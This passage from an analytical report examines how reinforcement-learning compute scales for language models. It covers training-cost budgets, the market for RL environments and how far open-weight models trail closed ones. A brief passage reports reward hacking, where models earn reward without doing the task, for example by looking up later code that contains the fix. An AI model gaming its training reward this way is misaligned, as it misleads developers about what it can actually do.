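C is the RL compute, S is the score at a reference amount C₀, and G is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in compute. If G is 15, a model that scores 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours reaches 55% after 10,000 and 70% after 100,000. The first 15-point gain takes 9,000 more GPU-hours, and the second takes another 90,000.

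The second curve flattens at a ceiling:

score = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the score before RL, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score climbs. The middle of this curve is nearly a straight line when compute is plotted on a log scale, so a straight line and the curve can fit a short run equally well. A percentage score has to flatten eventually, but it is an open question how soon it does so and how much the ceiling depends on the base model and the training tasks.

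### OpenAI's charts and Ord's calculation

When OpenAI launched o1 in 2024, it published two charts of the model's AIME scores, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute, which is how long the model thinks before answering. Neither compute axis had numbers, but Toby Ord, in *How well does RL scale*, judged from the spacing that each covered about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, extra RL raised the score from about 33% to 66%, and longer thinking raised it from about 20% to 80%. On the o3 chart described in the previous section, the score rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in compute, or 15.5 points per increase.

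Ord based his argument, published in October 2025, on the ratio between the two slopes. RL needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does for the same gain, so ten times the RL compute helps about as much as using three times as many tokens per answer. He combined this with earlier estimates, by Jones and by Epoch AI, that a thousandfold increase in inference matches a hundredfold increase in pretraining, roughly the jump from one GPT generation to the next. Inference needs three tenfold increases to match that jump, so RL would need six, or a million times the compute.

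RL was cheap to scale while it made up a small share of training. Ord estimated that a millionfold rise in RL compute had at most doubled the total cost of training, but that another such rise would multiply it by about a million. He expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before cheap RL scaling ended. He concluded in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that most later gains from this approach would have to come from longer reasoning, which raises the cost of every answer.

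The millionfold figure is fragile. Ord's own chart readings, 60 points and 33, give a ratio of 1.8 rather than 2, which alone lowers the figure to under 300,000-fold. Jones's estimate came from programs that play board games. Neither point makes another GPT-sized jump affordable through RL alone. The more doubtful assumption is that the slope stays the same when developers change the tasks, the algorithm or the base model.

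### A forecast tested at 100,000 GPU-hours

The largest published test of whether such curves are predictive is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta and several universities. They used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200s, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems. Every 100 training steps, they tested the model on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each.

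The researchers fitted the flattening curve to the early part of a run, then let the run continue. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the scores out to 100,000 and had a ceiling of 64.5%. A formula of the kind used for pretraining, fitted to the same hours, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

The table shows how much of the possible gain each version of the training had achieved at three budgets, calculated from the published curve values. The dollar figures use Nebius's October price of $8.50 an hour for the similar B200. The last column extrapolates the curves beyond the longest run.

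| Version | Ceiling | 2,000 GPU-hours ($17,000) | 20,000 GPU-hours ($170,000) | 200,000 GPU-hours ($1.7 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 39% of the gain | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| Batch 2.7 times as large | 64.5% | 5% | 74% | 99% |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 64.5% | 4% | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 22% | 93% | Nearly 100% |

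With the standard recipe, a team that has spent $170,000 would gain almost nothing by spending ten times more. Larger batches and longer attempts raise the ceiling but give much worse results at first, so a team comparing recipes on a $17,000 budget would pick the one that does worse at $1.7 million. The margin of error on each ceiling is about two points, so the 3.5-point differences are real but small.

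The larger model has the highest ceiling, and it overtook the smaller one with a sixth as much RL compute. Computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe, without more RL training. This change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in the final recipe, where other changes had already removed the instability.

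These ceilings seem to conflict with OpenAI's straight line over four tenfold steps. One explanation is that OpenAI changed its recipe, tasks or base model as it used more compute. A series of curves, each flattening a little higher than the last, can together look like a straight line. In that case the line describes the progress of a whole research programme, and a team that only runs an old recipe for longer would fall below it.

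### What the base model contributes

In chess, researchers can vary pretraining and RL together using little compute. For *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then ran RL on chess puzzles with 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Each tenfold increase in RL compute raised the score by a fixed amount, which was larger for models that had seen more games in pretraining. The loss at the end of pretraining also predicted the final score very closely. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on maths text, with between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining.

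A developer with a better base model therefore starts at a higher level of performance and gains more from each further tenfold increase in RL compute. A small team that downloads a strong base model gets both advantages, but a lab with an even stronger private model gains more from every GPU-hour of RL than the team does.

Shen and colleagues' results also weaken Ord's case for an approaching limit, because returns to pretraining diminish too. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A lab can therefore be sensible to spend heavily on RL even if each step costs ten times more than the last. Whether these proportions hold for models thousands of times larger is unknown, and Shen and colleagues couldn't locate most of the ceilings because their runs were too short to reach them.

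Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two curves in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B for 200 steps, fitted both curves, then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The fits were often almost indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, the model trained only on maths stayed close to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and some coding problems flattened out. Predictions were good for maths but unreliable for coding and planning, so even within one model the shape of the curve depended on the training problems and the skill measured.

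Unlike Cursor's results, their study also tests whether RL adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They gave the base and trained models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. In maths, the trained models usually did better on a single attempt but often solved fewer problems within 1,024. On BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solved, RL raised the single-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that both results can arise when RL only changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. If that is what happens, the base model largely determines how well the trained model can perform.

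### Larger models and tasks with many steps

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports fixed-step gains on training tasks as the number of RL steps grew, and smooth gains on tasks kept out of training. The share of tasks solved at least once in 16 attempts also rose, whereas it stayed nearly flat in Shen and colleagues' larger chess models. Meta plots these gains against RL steps and gives no compute figures, so outsiders can't work out how much a tenfold increase in GPU-hours would add.

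For tool-using work, Cursor's results suggest a rough estimate of 27 points on Terminal-Bench per tenfold increase in compute, based on the 7.6-point gain from Composer 2 to 2.5 with 1.9 times the compute. The effect of compute alone is probably smaller, since Cursor also changed its tasks and training method.

Games offer a cleaner test of many-step tasks, though not with language models. In the Google DeepMind study *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game. They compared the agents' results on the same game levels and rated them with Elo scores, as in chess. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute would do better than the smaller one about 80% of the time.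 The study's fitted scaling laws held at ten and a hundred times the compute used to fit them.

The agents' Elo ratings followed a predictable curve, but their raw scores from the same games did not. Benchmark percentages could similarly flatten or jump while the underlying skill rises steadily. In Craftax, the best model size did not grow smoothly with compute, so Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting a scaling law in every environment. A curve measured on maths problems is therefore weak evidence about software repair or office work.

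### What shifts the curve

Labs have strong commercial reasons to look for a better curve instead of spending a million times more on the existing one. Khatri and colleagues improved the curve by letting the rollout machines switch to new weights in the middle of an attempt, as INTELLECT-3's did. The machines sat idle for less time and the data stayed fresher, so the model approached its ceiling with less compute.

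Many reported improvements are harder to judge. Gholipour and colleagues define efficiency as the cost of reaching a given quality, which depends on both the cost of generating each attempt and how much the model learns from it. Only 12 of the 80 methods they compare have reported gains on both. The savings from faster generation can be cancelled out if the model then needs more attempts to learn the same thing.

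Better tasks and scoring are another route to gains. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats feedback quality as something developers can improve with more compute, since a model that judges intermediate steps gives more information than a final right-or-wrong score but takes GPU time to run. SemiAnalysis' *the future of meta superintelligence* calls RL the most important scaling law for AI today and describes a fast-growing industry that sells practice tasks. Three suppliers, Mercor, Surge and Handshake, each have more than $1 billion in annual recurring revenue. SemiAnalysis expects continued gains partly because the supply of good training data can grow with demand.

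Frontier scores kept rising quickly after Ord wrote. In April 2026 Meta reported that Muse Spark scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, while DeepSeek-V3.2 had scored 17.9% in Prime Intellect's comparison a few months earlier. But Meta's figure comes from a mode in which several agents work in parallel, and Meta had also rebuilt its pretraining, which it says now needs less than a tenth of the compute for the same capability. Outsiders cannot separate the effects of those changes from the effect of RL. The rise is evidence against a general slowdown, but Ord's claim was about how much RL compute further gains require, and he expected gains from longer thinking to continue.

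### What a small budget captures

If the fixed-step curve holds, a small budget gets a large part of the gain. On OpenAI's o3 chart, a model with 1% of the final RL compute would have scored about 57%, halfway from 26% to 88%, and one with 10% would have scored about 72%. If the ceiling curve holds, a small budget gets even more of the gain, since the standard recipe in the table gets close to its ceiling for $170,000.

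A small team can also make up for some of its shortfall in RL compute by having its model use more tokens per answer. By Ord's rule, offsetting a 250-fold shortfall takes about 16 times as many tokens. A lab with hundreds of millions of users could hardly afford that, but it might be cheap for a university that needs a few thousand answers. This works only if longer thinking still helps, and Ord notes that on some tests the gains stop early. The team also needs to do enough RL for its model to make good use of long reasoning.

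The same curves can be used to estimate the benefit of dispersal. A 37% saving, the largest in the tests described earlier, is equivalent to having 1.6 times as much compute, or a fifth of a tenfold increase on a log scale. On OpenAI's line, that adds about three points on the AIME, or one problem in 30. On the standard recipe's curve, it would raise a 2,000 GPU-hour run from 39% to about 61% of the possible gain, but a 20,000 GPU-hour run only from 98% to 99%. Dispersal therefore helps most while a model is still improving quickly with more compute.

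Long tasks could put teams with small budgets at a disadvantage. Suppose a task needs 50 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 0.5% of attempts, and one that is right 99% of the time finishes about 60%. Steady progress on single steps would look like a sudden new ability on the whole task, and a team that ran out of money at 90% would have a model that almost always fails the task.

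The weaker model would also learn more slowly. With a 0.5% success rate, about 92% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no success, and a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from such groups. Each attempt also takes more compute and time, because the model has to reread a growing record of its work and wait for tools to respond. Intermediate rewards can help if someone builds and checks them.

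There is little published evidence for such a threshold. In Shen and colleagues' chess models, RL widened the search for good moves but barely deepened it, and the models still struggled with lines of more than five moves. Those models were tiny, though. Small budgets have also produced clear gains on shorter tool-using tasks, such as Ramp's spreadsheet searches with at most 15 turns. Khatri and colleagues left tool use and long interactions to future work. A direct test would hold the base model fixed and raise RL compute tenfold, then tenfold again, on tasks that take people days. Few organisations outside the frontier labs could pay for that test.

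## Which costs remain when the rollouts are cheap?

Cheaper GPUs barely change the cost of writing, checking and hosting the tasks a model practises on. Salaries and the cost of the learner are also largely unaffected. The cost of experiments and failed runs falls partly, because they consist partly of rollouts.

### What developers pay for RL environments

An RL environment for office work may be a working copy of a program such as Excel, with hundreds of tasks and a grader that scores each attempt. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at environment start-ups, newer AI companies and frontier labs what such environments cost. Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) gives a price for copied websites. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports what Chinese developers pay for recordings of people using software. Those prices are converted below at seven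 yuan to the dollar.

| Purchase | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the ordinary price | Barber and Denain |
| Record of one user session (China) | About $140–430 | Huxiu |
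| Full recording of one piece of work (China) | About $1,400 | Huxiu |

Contracts for environments often run to six or seven figures a quarter. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies at $20,000 each, though it can reuse them for later models. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, about a quarter of what it spent on research computing in 2025.

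Most of the money pays for people, and lower GPU rents don't reduce their fees. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026) reports, from a financial document obtained by The Information, that Mercor, one of the largest data suppliers, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and passes about two-thirds of its revenue to the doctors, lawyers and other experts it contracts.

For a small developer, buying a task can cost far more than the compute to train on it. INTELLECT-3's RL cost roughly $400 a step for 256 problems, or $1.60 per problem, so buying a $200 task costs more than training on it 100 times. The Nemotron run described earlier used 2,500 office tasks and about $12,000 of GPU time. At market prices, those tasks would have cost between $500,000 and $5 million. Cutting the GPU bill by 37% would have saved enough to buy between two and 22 of them.

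Long tasks narrow the gap. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assume 64 attempts per task at 500,000 tokens each, priced at the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged for Grok 4's output. The compute for each task then costs $480 in one run, or $2,400 if a lab uses the task in five runs. They conclude that labs should pay thousands of dollars for each task, because a bad one wastes the compute. Their company, Mechanize, sells RL environments. They took the figure of 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, but according to DeepSeek's paper it used 16, which would lower the compute to $120 a run. API prices also include the seller's margin. A post on Redwood Research's blog puts the compute for a hard coding task at $10 to $1,000, and a commenter there thinks that is too low by a factor of ten or a hundred.

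The advice to avoid bad tasks holds at any of these figures. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task, for example by looking up the later version of the code that contains the fix. Removing such loopholes takes many rounds of checking. Even widely used public tasks have faults. Huxiu notes that OpenAI dropped the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified after finding substantive problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited, though it had chosen to audit tasks that models often failed.

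Cheap rollouts do help with difficult tasks, because a developer can run more attempts and learn from tasks that another would have to discard. Several interviewees wanted a model to solve a task in at least 2–3% of attempts. At 2%, a group of 16 attempts has only a 28% chance of containing a success, and the learner gets nothing from a group without one. A group of 64 has a 73% chance.

### Open collections and resold tasks

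Prime Intellect runs the Environments Hub, a public registry of environments that anyone can download. The company's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) reports that outside contributors built more than 400 environments and tests in two months, many for cash bounties. It also announces hundreds of thousands of dollars in further grants. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) introduces the OpenEnv Hub, a second collection that Meta and Hugging Face have started.

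Senghaas and colleagues trained INTELLECT-3 entirely on free, open environments, with 21,200 maths problems, 8,600 programming problems, 29,300 science questions, 11,600 logic puzzles and 2,200 web-research questions. They also stored more than 20,000 ready-made software projects for repair tasks. Most of the problems came from existing public datasets, so the work was in filtering out easy ones and building reliable checkers.

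Developers can also generate coding tasks automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which began with 450,000 proposed code changes on the software-sharing site GitHub. A language model worked out how to install each project, and a program kept only changes that made a failing test pass without breaking others. This left 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the original changes.

Office tasks are harder to collect for free, because few companies publish their records and each application needs a convincing copy. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many people produce buggy website copies that are useless for training. Most specialist suppliers sell to labs under closed contracts, according to Kourabi and Patel.

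Resale may help latecomers. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* explains that a vendor can resell a non-exclusive environment at almost no extra cost, and that the environment loses value as models improve. A start-up content with last year's environments should therefore be able to pay less than the first buyer did. Even so, industry sources told Forbes that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, or more than $80 million each on average, partly on off-the-shelf sets of this kind (Forbes' *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*).

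### The CPU servers behind coding tasks

A model that practises programming needs a separate computer, real or simulated, for each attempt in progress, so that it can run code and the grader can test that code. These computers use ordinary processors (CPUs), which the developer has to rent in addition to the GPUs.

Prime Intellect aimed to fit 256 environments on each server, so the 4,000 or so that INTELLECT-3 used at once would have filled about 16 servers. At an assumed $4 an hour each, the servers would cost $64 an hour, or 7% of the $960 an hour for the run's 480 GPUs at $2 each. A server can hold that many environments because each one sits idle while the model writes. When an environment failed, Prime Intellect excluded the model's attempt from training, so unreliable CPU servers also waste the GPU time spent on those attempts.

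The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes hundreds of thousands of training environments, each a small virtual machine with a full set of development tools, including a browser. Each cluster could start more than 500 of them a second. Cursor also ran a private copy of its product's servers so that the model could practise with the real tools. At INTELLECT-3's density, 200,000 environments would fill about 780 servers and cost some $3,100 an hour, but Cursor's are heavier, so fewer would fit on a server. Cursor has not published its cost, and a newcomer would also have to build or rent the system that runs the environments.

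### Experiments and failed runs

A published run cost usually covers only the run that worked. If a team tries ten recipes at a tenth of full scale, then has to repeat the full run because the first attempt failed near the end, it spends about three times the published cost.

The failures can be obscure. Cursor found that a fast, slightly inaccurate method of GPU arithmetic made training collapse after about a hundred RL steps but was harmless in another number format. A team following Cursor's report can avoid that mistake, but will meet others on different hardware or with a different model.

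Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, ten times the cost of its final runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, about eight times the cost of its final runs, and MiniMax spent $141 million, a little over four times. The spending beyond the final runs went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

These ratios are rough, and they measure money, not FLOP. Experiments leave GPUs idle more often than a final run does, so the gap in useful arithmetic is smaller. MiniMax's high share for final runs depends on its Hailuo video models. Without them the share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, which Denain and Wu call a lower bound because they could not remove the matching research spending. In a separate essay, Epoch AI takes the spending at MiniMax and Z.ai as evidence that copying the leaders doesn't remove the cost of experiments.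 It adds that large labs copy small ones too, especially when the small ones publish.

Scattered GPUs reduce this cost only partly. They save the same percentage on rollouts in a failed run as in a successful one. Hourly billing may help more than a low price, since a team can stop paying while it works out what went wrong. But dispersal also causes its own failures, such as stale rollouts and cheating contributors, which someone has to diagnose.

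### The learner for a trillion-parameter model

Full training of a large model needs much more memory than running it. For each weight, a learner using the common Adam method, as Cursor did, typically stores the weight, the change it is about to make, and two running averages of past changes. At four bytes per value, that is 16 bytes per weight, or about 16.6 terabytes for Kimi K2.5. Eleven servers with eight B200s each would just hold this, not counting the text being processed.

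At Nebius's October price of $8.50 per GPU-hour, those 88 GPUs cost about $750 an hour, $126,000 for a week and $540,000 for 30 days. Free rollouts don't reduce that bill, and a learner this small would be slow. Cursor also kept spare servers running so that it could replace failed ones without stopping.

Training only a LoRA adapter avoids most of the extra storage, though the base model still has to fit in memory. A developer can also move some of the data to CPU memory, which slows training steps.

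### Staff, evaluation, safety testing and serving

Company accounts show how much AI developers spend on things other than research computing. The next table gives shares of total spending, calculated from figures that Epoch AI compiled. Anthropic's figures come from press reports of its own projections and don't separate staff from other costs.

| Share of spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
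|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | | 27% | 15% |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

Combined with Denain and Wu's ratios, these shares imply that final training runs accounted for roughly 7% of all spending at Z.ai and 10% at MiniMax, although the periods don't match exactly. Even so, free rollouts in the final runs would have saved each company less than these percentages, because the runs also included pretraining.

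Serving costs depend on the size of the model and the number of users. A 32-billion-parameter model fits on one H100, which costs about $2,000 a month at October's average price. A model of K2.5's size needs a whole B200 server, which costs about $49,000 a month at Nebius's rate, even if hardly anyone uses it. Anthropic's serving costs came to 60% of its revenue. A university can avoid the expense by publishing a model's weights and letting others run it.

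Evaluation consists mostly of rollouts, so cheap GPUs reduce its cost. INTELLECT-3's attempts cost ten cents each, including the learner's share. At that rate, a test with 16,000 attempts, such as Khatri and colleagues', would cost at most $1,600. Cursor went further and ran each test on a fixed copy of its product, with GPUs reserved for testing.

Neither Cursor nor Prime Intellect has published what its safety testing cost. The closest figure available is for OpenAI's monitoring, which adds about 20% to the inference it covers. That figure excludes the cost of the people who read the alerts.

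### Two illustrative budgets

The university group in the table trains an 8-billion-parameter model on open maths and coding tasks. Its final run costs $6,000, close to Open-Reasoner-Zero's budget for a model of similar size. Two doctoral students and a part-time postdoctoral researcher work on the project for a year.

The start-up trains a model of INTELLECT-3's size for office work. It uses the same 740,000 GPU-hours, including experiments, which cost about $2 million at October's average H100 price. It buys 2,500 non-exclusive tasks at $1,000 each, five website copies and one close copy of a complex product. Twenty people work for half a year at an annual cost of $300,000 each.

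Both budgets assume that rollouts make up 73% of the GPU bill for training and experiments, and that evaluation consists entirely of rollouts. Experiments cost four times as much as the final run at the university and three times as much at the start-up. The figures for staff, CPU servers, evaluation, safety testing and serving are assumptions.

| Item | University | University, rollouts at half price | Start-up | Start-up, rollouts at half price |
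|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run: rollouts | $4,400 | $2,200 | $360,000 | $180,000 |
| Final run: learner | $1,600 | $1,600 | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| Experiments and failed runs | $24,000 | $15,200 | $1,500,000 | $950,000 |
| RL environments and scoring | $5,000 | $5,000 | $2,900,000 | $2,900,000 |
| CPU servers | $2,000 | $2,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Staff | $150,000 | $150,000 | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
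| Evaluation | $3,000 | $1,500 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Safety testing | Staff time | Staff time | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Serving, first six months | None | None | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| **Total** | **$190,000** | **$177,500** | **$8,500,000** | **$7,720,000** |

Staff account for 79% of the university's budget, so halving the price of rollouts cuts the total by only 7%, even though it cuts the GPU bill by 38%. In many groups, scholarships or a department already cover the salaries. The group then has to find only the remaining $40,000, and halving the price of rollouts saves 31% of that.

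Staff and environments cost the start-up about $3 million each and together make up 69% of its budget. Halving the price of rollouts would save 9% of the budget, but the real saving is probably 3–5%, because a model of this size needs servers with several data-centre GPUs, which cost only 16–29% less when dispersed. If the start-up wanted exclusive use of its environments, at four times the price, they would cost $11.6 million, more than the rest of its budget combined.

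## Does concentrated compute still secure a lasting lead?

Halving the price of rollouts would save the start-up in the last example at most 9% of its budget, too little to threaten companies that spend billions. Small developers have still come closer to the frontier than their budgets suggest, mainly by starting from other companies' weights. How long the large labs' lead lasts therefore depends on how quickly rivals can copy a new capability and whether the labs keep reaching new ones first.

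### How a lead could pay for itself

The argument for a lasting lead is that an advantage in compute compounds. A lab with more compute trains a better model and runs more experiments on how to train the next one. Customers pay for the better model, and the lab spends that revenue on more compute. With more compute and faster research, the lab starts each round further ahead.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, sets out much of this reasoning and is the source of the access and performance effects described in the first section. It adapts both effects from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data.

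The fixed-step curve from the section on RL compute shows how the two effects occur together. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, and a lab uses ten times as much compute as a follower. The lab scores 55 and the follower 40. Better chips and algorithms then make everyone's training ten times as efficient. The follower reaches 55, the lab's old score, which is the access effect. The lab reaches 70, which is the performance effect. The gap is still 15 points, and on this curve no efficiency gain that both share equally would close it.

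Pilz and colleagues think the real gap grows, because the leaders also raise their spending faster than anyone else, keep their best algorithms secret and sometimes design their own chips. The cycle would be hardest to break if the leaders could use models to automate research on chips and algorithms and so improve their own efficiency, a possibility the paper raises in a footnote.

Companies are clearly spending revenue on compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023.

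But the argument doesn't hold where extra performance stops being useful. Leaders then gain nothing from further efficiency, and followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s.

### The case for fast copying

The opposing argument starts from the access effect, in which a capability that one lab has today becomes much cheaper to reproduce within months as methods spread and hardware improves. A company that reproduces it then publishes the weights, so everyone else gets the capability without paying for pretraining. With dispersed RL, a small team can then adapt the model to its own tasks on GPUs rented by the hour. On this view, the leaders are paying for research that their competitors soon get almost for free.

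Some advocates go further and want to replace the company that publishes the weights. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024), on an early pretraining run by Prime Intellect, argues that rising costs are concentrating the industry and that open-source developers lack the compute to match the largest labs. It suggests that a community could eventually pool more compute than any single data centre has. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that decentralised training addresses the compute bottleneck directly, if developers can divide training into pieces that fit on consumer hardware.

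The networks measured so far are nowhere near that scale. The simpler version of the argument depends only on well-funded companies continuing to publish strong weights soon after the frontier advances, not on these networks.

### How far behind open-weight models were in 2026

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. An Epoch AI estimate from before then was three months and 7 points, so the gap has widened slightly.

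That eight-point gap can be read as a lag of four months, but it is also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Some releases also trail by more than the average. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 when it came out in January, a level GPT-5 had passed almost six months earlier.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking skills in mid-2026. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. A harder test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take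 a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the same model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a shorter gap on the widely used Artificial Analysis index, where GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier.

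The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses a version of the Artificial Analysis index that stays comparable over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Nobody had published a stronger open-weight model by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. By then, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the top closed-model score to 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was six months behind.

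| Open-weight model | Test | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available since January 2026 | General index | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 | General index | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Broad suite, including a private test | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attack | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months | AISI |
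| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Broad suite | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 2 months at release, 3 by December | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | General index | 6 months | Raschka |

GLM-5.2 has four lags in the table, ranging from 3.4 to almost seven months. The longest comes from the longest task, but AISI has only a few simulations of that kind, so it treats the result as weaker evidence.

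The gap has lasted for years, and its size shows no clear trend. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 days in 2025 and Kimi K3 by 95 days in 2026. Each capability stays exclusive for a few months, and by the time followers have it, the leaders have newer ones, much as the performance effect predicts.

The lead over Chinese models may widen soon. Tom's Hardware estimates that tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. It reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the current Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, but Artificial Analysis had recently changed its methodology, and Chinese models do worse on the tests it added.

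### What the public lag leaves out

Developers can train on problems that resemble public tests, and some of those tests are nearly solved. The next table shows part of CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and three closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. In ExploitBench, it must turn known browser flaws into working attacks.

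| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (public software repairs) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (private software test) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

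GLM-5.2, the open-weight model, matches the others on maths and science questions, where followers can catch up because no model has much room left to improve. On CAISI's private software test, it scores about half as much as GPT-5.5 and well below Opus 4.6. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability lay between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

The lag also covers only capabilities that an open-weight model has already matched. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking skill, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warns that its four-to-seven-month figure doesn't predict when open-weight models will make similar jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, released three months after the April jumps, was significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models.

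Models that labs hold back are harder to account for. Every estimate above starts counting on the day a closed model becomes available, but the lab had the model before then. The lag between finished models is

public lag + time the closed lab waited − time the open developer waited

If a lab tests a model for four months before selling it, and the open developer publishes a month after finishing, a four-month gap between their releases means a seven-month gap between the finished models. Raschka raises the same caveat about private models, and none of these estimates corrects for it. Epoch AI's data lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased, with no index score.

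Even a released model may be stronger inside the company. CAISI's capability tests used versions of the closed models with system-level safeguards switched off, while ordinary customers get versions that block some requests. The period before release matters most to the argument for a lasting lead, because the lab can use its best model for research while nobody outside can use or imitate it.

Alibaba withheld the weights of a recent flagship model, so the best Chinese model and the best open-weight model are not always the same.

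### What extra compute bought

Followers can trail the leaders by only a few months while using much less compute. The table compares three models using Epoch AI's index scores and compute estimates. Epoch AI rates its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

| Model | Release | Index score | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 147.4 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
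| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

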